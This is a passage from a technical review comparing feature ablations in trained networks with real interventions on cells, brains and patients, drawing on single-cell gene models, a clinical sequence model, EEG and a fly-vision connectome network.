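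A high rescue score is therefore a reason to try a lasting edit, but the edited model needs its own tests. The experimenter should measure *b* in new abnormal runs with no ablation in place, and train new probes, including a nonlinear one, to look for the feature. They should also train a copy of the edited model a little further, on the kind of data it will be given later, and measure *b* again. If the fault comes back in the copy, the training data probably still make the feature useful, and changing the data may help more than removing the feature again.

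## Ablation in a model compared with measured interventions on cells, brains and patients

The edits described so far change a network. For a language model, that is the aim, because the network's behavior is the problem. But in a network trained on cells, brain recordings or hospital records, ablating a feature only changes a calculation about a patient and does not affect the patient as a drug would. A feature could have a perfect rescue score and still correspond to nothing a doctor could usefully act on.

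*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) says that interpretability research explains the model, not the world. One of its examples is a study of networks that learned to predict planetary orbits accurately without learning Newton's mechanics. Ablations could show how such a network makes its predictions, but they would not tell us much about gravity.

### Why the two can disagree

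Most models of cells and patients learn from observation only. Suppose that two genes, A and B, are both more active in cells that are dividing quickly, and that neither affects the other. Write *C* for the speed of division, and let

$$A = C + e_A, \qquad B = C + e_B$$

where *C* and the two noise terms are independent, with variance one. The best linear prediction of B from A then has a slope of ½. If A is 2 units above average in some cell, a network that has learned this slope will predict that B is 1 unit above average, and ablating its feature for A will remove that unit. Knocking down A in the real cell would not change B at all. The network has made no mistake, since low A really is a sign of slow division, and the ablation correctly shows that the prediction depended on A.

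*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas et al., 2026) gives an example from research on decision-making. The brain activity behind a choice might follow its input, add up evidence over time, or fall into one of two stable states. These three mechanisms can produce indistinguishable recordings, so more data of the same kind would not help tell them apart. However, the mechanisms would respond differently to an electrical pulse.

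A second difficulty is that no physical action sets one feature and leaves the others alone. A feature in a model of gene activity usually covers many genes, while a knockdown acts on one gene and changes many features through its downstream effects. An electrode stimulates whatever cells are near it. Someone therefore has to translate the feature into an available intervention, and that translation can fail even if the feature is good.

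Living systems also adapt to an intervention, whereas a network's weights stay fixed during an ablation. A cell may make more of a substitute protein, and a doctor may change the dose. Ablation can put the network in an off-distribution state. A drug can also put a cell in a state unlike anything in the training data, where even the unedited network may predict badly.

### Gene knockdowns and the features of single-cell models

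The most detailed comparisons concern Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers trained on the gene activity of about 30 million and 33 million single cells, respectively. Their tokens are genes, and they learn by predicting some genes from others. Biologists can test such predictions with CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), which blocks the cell from reading a chosen gene. One large experiment used CRISPRi on thousands of genes in K562 cells, a human leukaemia line.

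In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of both models. About 52% of Geneformer's features matched at least one known pathway, function or similar group of genes. Kendiukhov then zeroed 50 well-annotated features in layer 11, one at a time, and compared the effect on the genes in each feature's annotation with the effect on all other genes. The median ratio of the first effect to the second was 2.36, and one feature, linked to cell differentiation, reached 114.5.

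The method itself partly produces ratios above 1, because a feature's annotation comes from the genes at which it is strongest, and removing the feature changes those positions most. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, which means no specificity, but that test gave every gene the same expression value because the real values were no longer available.

For the comparison with knockdowns, Kendiukhov worked in the other direction, feeding Geneformer data from cells in which CRISPRi had suppressed one gene and looking for features that changed. Of 100 knockdowns, 92 changed at least one feature. Of the 100 genes, 48 code for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. But the responding features matched the factor's known targets for only 3 of those 48.

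An SAE trained on a wider range of tissues raised the count to 5 of 48. None of the original three was among the five, so the increase looks more like noise than improvement. Kendiukhov attributes the limit to Geneformer, whose training rewards knowledge of which genes occur together, and not to the SAE. That is plausible, but changing the SAE's training data rules out only one way the SAE could be the cause. The test may also be too weak to detect much. It used 20 cells per knockdown, an average of only 2.5 features responded, and the database of known targets is far from complete.

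#### Effects of one feature on another

*Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) used ablation to trace how features affect each other. Kendiukhov zeroed each of 120 Geneformer features in turn in 200 cells and measured the change in every feature of the later layers. An effect counted if its average was more than half a standard deviation and the feature changed in the same direction in over 70% of the cells. Kendiukhov calls these effects "model-internal" causality to distinguish them from regulation in real cells.

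The effects were highly repeatable inside the model. Kendiukhov repeated the test on 20 of the features with 50 cells instead of 200. Effects that passed the threshold both times had a correlation of 0.973 between the two runs and always had the same sign.

To compare the effects of ablating features with gene knockdowns, Kendiukhov represented each feature by its 15 most characteristic genes, so one effect between two features became up to 225 predictions about pairs of genes. If zeroing the first feature weakened the second, knocking down a gene from the first set should lower the expression of genes in the second. The predicted direction was right for 52.08% of 785,087 pairs in K562 cells and for 56.40% of pairs in RPE1 cells, a line from the human retina.

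Guessing would not give 50% here, because both the predictions and the measurements are lopsided. If a share *p* of the predictions and a share *q* of the measurements are negative, and the two are unrelated, they agree with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

With *p* = 0.85 and *q* = 0.59, the chance level is about 0.56. The exact chance levels were 52.06% for K562 and 56.05% for RPE1, so the predictions beat chance by a few hundredths of a percentage point in one cell line and about a third of a point in the other. Predicted and measured effect sizes had practically no correlation.

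The results looked slightly better for pairs in which laboratory evidence shows that the first gene's protein binds to DNA near the second gene, with accuracy 0.89 points above chance in K562 cells and 1.03 points in RPE1. Kendiukhov treats this as a weak but detectable signal. But with 3,545 and 5,009 pairs, the standard errors are about 0.8 and 0.7 points even if every pair is independent, so neither result is clearly different from chance. Among these pairs, stronger effects in Geneformer went with slightly *smaller* measured responses (correlations of −0.12 and −0.17). Kendiukhov suggests that cells may buffer their most important targets, in which case adaptation would be hiding a real causal link.

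The failure should be interpreted cautiously for two reasons. Converting one feature's effect on another into 225 gene pairs is crude and could hide a correct prediction among many wrong ones. It is also unclear from the paper whether the ablations kept the SAE error term. If they didn't, the SAE's own errors would add to the measured effects consistently in every run.

#### Attention heads ranked as regulatory

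Researchers often treat strong attention from one gene to another in these models as a sign that one regulates the other. In *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, Kendiukhov (2026) ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they recovered known pairs of transcription factors and targets. Kendiukhov then removed heads and measured how well attention still predicted which genes would respond to each of 280 knockdowns.

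| Heads removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| 5 most "regulatory" | 0.704 |
| 20 most "regulatory" | 0.703 |
| 50 most "regulatory" | 0.701 |
| 20 random | 0.697 |
| 5 least "regulatory" | 0.706 |

None of the losses from removing regulatory heads was significant. The loss from removing 20 random heads was small but highly significant, so the heads that looked most like gene regulation seemed to matter less than random ones.

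The order of the layers might explain this result. The unedited score of 0.704 is also the score Kendiukhov gives for attention in layer 13, and the heads that best match known regulation tend to be in late layers. If the scores in the ablation test came from layer 13, removing heads in layers 14 to 17 could not have changed them, whereas a random set would include many earlier heads, which could. Removing every head in layer 14 did leave the score at exactly 0.704.

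The results for scGPT were less striking. That test measured how well the model still recovered known regulatory pairs, not responses to knockdowns. Removing the 20 top-ranked heads did less damage than removing 20 random ones in immune and kidney cells and more damage in brain cells, but all three differences were within the spread of the random sets. The test therefore did not show that the ranked heads were reliably more or less important than random ones.

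A much simpler measure, the variance of a gene's activity across cells, predicted better than attention whether the gene would respond to a knockdown, with an AUROC of 0.881. A gene that varies a lot is likely to register as changed whatever the experimenter does, so this measure needs no information about which gene was knocked down. Adding attention to a model that already used variance and two other simple properties of each gene changed the AUROC by −0.0004. The same procedure easily detected regulatory links planted in simulated data, so this result was not simply due to an insensitive procedure.

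Attention did contain some information about regulation. For the nine transcription factors with enough known targets, attention in layer 17 separated targets from other genes with an average AUROC of 0.672. But choosing intervention targets requires predicting what a knockdown will do, and finding a regulatory link is not enough to predict that, because a cell can compensate for the loss of a real regulator.

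### Warfarin in a model of hospital records

Warfarin slows blood clotting, and doctors monitor its effect with a blood test called the INR (international normalised ratio), which rises as clotting slows. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) studies FlatASCEND, a small transformer that generates sequences of diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. In its simulated histories, INR rises more in patients who receive warfarin than in those who don't, by 0.052 on the paper's measure.

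They suppressed the SAE features that were most active on high INR results and regenerated the histories for 200 patients. If the features carry the effect of warfarin, suppressing them should reduce the difference between the two groups, so the change should be negative. For comparison, they suppressed 10 to 20 random feature sets of the same size.

| Edit | Change with INR features | Average change with random features | Range with random features |
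|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, SAE error left out | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
| Layer 6, SAE error kept | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| Layer 9, SAE error kept | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| Layer 9, stronger scaling | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

The INR features had a larger effect than the random average in three of the four tests, but their effect never fell outside the random range. Even a result outside that range would have been weak evidence, because a feature set with no special effect still has a 1 in 11 chance of beating all ten random sets in a given direction. The largest change, −0.140, is well over twice the original difference of 0.052, so that edit would have reversed warfarin's apparent effect.

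Keeping the SAE error in place reduced the background noise about 86-fold. But when Sainsbury and colleagues trained SAEs from three random seeds, only 21% of layer 6 features had a close match in every run. Features that don't recur across runs are a poor basis for treatment decisions.

Even a clear result would not have answered the medical question. Suppressing the feature for a high INR makes the model behave as if the test result had been different, which is not the same as stopping warfarin. Hospital records also mix the effects of drugs with the decisions of doctors, who lower the dose when the INR is too high and raise the dose when the INR is too low. In a companion study, FlatASCEND's histories showed the correct direction for only 4 of 10 known drug effects.

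### Brain recordings and the size of the edit

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. In *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) removed the alpha band (8–12 cycles per second) from EEG recordings and measured how much this changed how often SAE features were active. As a control, they removed an equally wide band at 30–34 cycles per second. Across 27 combinations of network, dataset and layer, removing alpha changed this activity rate 7.33 times as much as the control did, on average.

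EEG signals are much stronger at low frequencies, so removing alpha also distorted the recordings 3.4 to 8.3 times as much, and the result does not by itself show that the features represent alpha waves. Cao and colleagues therefore matched the two edits in each trial by weakening the larger one until both changed the recording by the same squared distance. The average ratio fell from 7.33 to 1.42, and in 8 of the 27 combinations it was no longer above 1.

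What remained depended on the network. The average ratio was 1.81 for REVE, an EEG model, and 1.02 for DINOv3, an image model that received the recordings as pictures. It also depended on the definition of "the same size". When the researchers instead divided each response by the amount of signal power that the filter had removed, the ratio was 0.28, and the control band had the larger value in all 27 cases. In 23 of the 27 combinations, the features that responded most to alpha removal were on average slightly *less* active when alpha was strong, so they were not simple alpha detectors.

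These edits changed only the recording, not the brain. Filtering out alpha leaves the other rhythms unchanged, but when a person opens their eyes and their alpha waves fade, they also begin to see.

Comparisons between ablations and laboratory interventions have a similar problem, because the two can differ in size. Zeroing a feature removes all of it, but the typical CRISPRi knockdown in Kendiukhov's comparison left about 35% of the gene's normal RNA. A fair test would reduce the feature by a similar share, or compare the two interventions across several doses.

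### A network with the wiring of a fly

Ablation results should be easiest to translate from a network to biology when the network's parts stand for named cells. One such network, flyvis, models how fruit flies see motion. Its wiring comes from a connectome (a map of nerve cells and their connections), and training on videos set only the remaining 734 parameters. The developers released 50 trained copies, which share this wiring but differ in those parameters.

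*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) ablated each of the 604 types of connection between flyvis's cell types. As in language models, the results depended on the replacement value. A gradient estimate designed for zero-ablation had a rank correlation of 0.126 with the effects of replacing each connection's signal with its average from other clips. An estimate designed for that replacement had a rank correlation of 0.872.

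The replacement value also affected whether a small circuit seemed to exist. Dhawan searched ten of the copies for small sets of connections that could reproduce the network's response to at least six of eight clips of moving stripes while every other connection was ablated. With zero-ablation, the search found no such set of 60 or fewer connections. When each ablated connection carried its average signal from the same clip, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections.

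Those tiny circuits only seemed to compute the direction of motion, because the replacement values supplied the answer. These values were average signals, which differed according to which way the stripes were moving. Only 3 of the 16 circuits contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the cells that the output stage reads. A biologist who looked for the same few connections in a real fly would probably be wasting their time.

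Dhawan also silenced the model's T4 and T5 cells, which detect motion in real flies. In 40 of the 50 copies, the network then reproduced its response to at most two of the eight clips. Two copies still managed six. A researcher with only one copy could therefore have reached either conclusion, although all 50 have the same wiring. (The test can't show where the loss occurs, because silencing T4 and T5 also removes 8 of the 34 cell types that the output stage reads.)

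The model can also lack the behaviour a biologist wants to change. Real flies turn when they see certain stationary patterns of gradually changing brightness, and silencing T4 and T5 greatly reduces this response. None of the 50 copies responded as flies do to both versions of the pattern, so silencing cells in flyvis can't predict how to suppress that response.

### Silencing a cell and losing it

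Dhawan points out that silencing a cell type's output in a model is not the same as removing the cells. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, distinguish three easily confused interventions: holding a cell's activity at a fixed value, blocking its outgoing connections while it still responds to its inputs, and deleting it. They also note that, according to earlier research on brain lesions, suddenly silencing cells has a different effect from losing them.

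Suppose cell B fires when its total input exceeds 10. Cell A supplies a steady 6, and a signal from the eye adds 5, so B fires whenever the signal arrives. Silencing A leaves B with only 5, and the behaviour stops at once. If A dies, the behaviour also stops at first, but over the following weeks B may become more excitable until an input of 4 is enough. The signal then makes B fire again, so an experimenter who tested the animal a month after A died would find almost nothing wrong, even though sudden silencing makes A look essential.

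Ablation in a network with fixed weights is closer to sudden silencing, and it is a poor guide to a stroke, a degenerative disease or a drug taken for years. Retraining the network afterwards would allow some compensation, but a network's training algorithm is not a realistic model of how a brain recovers.

Whether a cell seems essential also depends on the task. Mahdavi and colleagues used a connectome-based walking simulator to look for small groups of neurons sufficient for a task. They always kept 145 input and output neurons and searched among the rest. A published circuit needed only three more neurons to sustain a walking rhythm, and removing any one of the three stopped the rhythm.

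Under a stricter standard, their best solution for rhythm added ten neurons, while their best solution for activating a wide range of motor neurons added four. The two solutions shared only three of the added neurons. The researchers say that all these results concern the simulator and are not evidence of what an animal needs.

### Models trained on stimulation

One way to narrow the gap is to include interventions in the training data. The state-space models of Tolle and colleagues describe brain activity by a short list of hidden variables *x*, which change over time according to

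$$x_{t+1} = m_t \odot g(x_t) + B u_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here *g* describes how the hidden variables affect each other, *u* is the electrical stimulation, *B* determines which variables it reaches, and ε is noise. The mask *m* is 0 for variables that the stimulation currently overrides and 1 for the rest (⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication). A second function turns the hidden variables into the recorded signals.

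The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, data from such a system determine the hidden variables up to their order, scale and zero point. The most practical condition requires that, for any two hidden variables, some stimulation acts on exactly one of them. In a fitted model of one patient's brain, only about 44% of pairs seemed to meet this condition, so the guarantee did not apply to it. The theory also assumes that stimulation completely overrides a variable, which a real electrode may not do.

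The patient had epilepsy, and electrodes in the brain had recorded responses to single pulses at 50 sites. Tolle and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear versions of the model on the trials from every site except one in the hippocampus, then predicted the responses to stimulation at that site. The correlation between predicted and measured signals was 0.71 for the nonlinear model and 0.37 for the linear one, so a controllability Gramian based on the linear model would have been unreliable. This tested the predictions against a measured intervention, but the test was easy because the nearest site in the training data was only 3.5 mm away.

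They also simulated stimulation at 77 sites, 33 of which had never received a real pulse. Doctors had labelled 26 of the 77 as epileptogenic, meaning the sites were involved in starting or spreading seizures or showed related abnormal activity. In the nonlinear model, stimulating these sites produced larger responses (by 1.08 standard deviations) and longer-lasting ones (by 0.75) than stimulating healthy sites. The linear model showed neither difference.

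The researchers call this a pilot. It concerns one patient, and neighbouring sites are not independent evidence because the model infers each site's input from its location. A strong response suggests that the tissue is excitable, but does not show that treating the site would stop the seizures.

### Testing a ranking against real interventions

None of these studies compares a ranking of features by rescue score with a ranking of real interventions by how far they restore a diseased cell or patient. The CRISPRi experiments come closest, but they measure how knockdowns change leukaemia or retinal cells in culture, not whether the cells return to a healthy state.

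A direct test would use diseased cells, matched healthy cells, and a measurement *b* that differs between them. The experimenter would rank features by rescue score, translate each into a knockdown or drug, and record the predicted order before any laboratory work. They would then measure *b* after each intervention and apply the same rescue formula. If the measured order matches the predicted one, the ranking works as a guide to treatment, whatever the features represent.

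The test data must not be used to train the model or the SAE, or to choose the layer and the features. Holding out whole genes, stimulation sites or patients is safest, because a model trained on one pulse at a site may predict the next pulse there well without having learned anything general. Predicting ordinary recordings is not an adequate substitute for predicting the effects of interventions. In simulations where Tolle and colleagues knew the true dynamics, their models could reconstruct recordings almost perfectly even after learning the wrong dynamics. The error became visible only when the models had to predict forward from a starting state.

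The comparison also needs simple baselines. A gene's variance predicted which genes respond to a knockdown better than attention did, and an equally simple property might pick targets better than rescue scores. The experimenter should repeat the ranking with retrained models and SAEs, and measure the real system both soon after the intervention and weeks later, in case the system adapts.

A rank correlation needs to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level with ten interventions, but only about 0.28 with fifty. Fifty knockdowns in cultured cells are realistic, and the epilepsy recordings show that fifty sites can be stimulated in a single patient. No patient could try fifty drugs, though, so a ranking of drug targets would need testing in cells or animals first.
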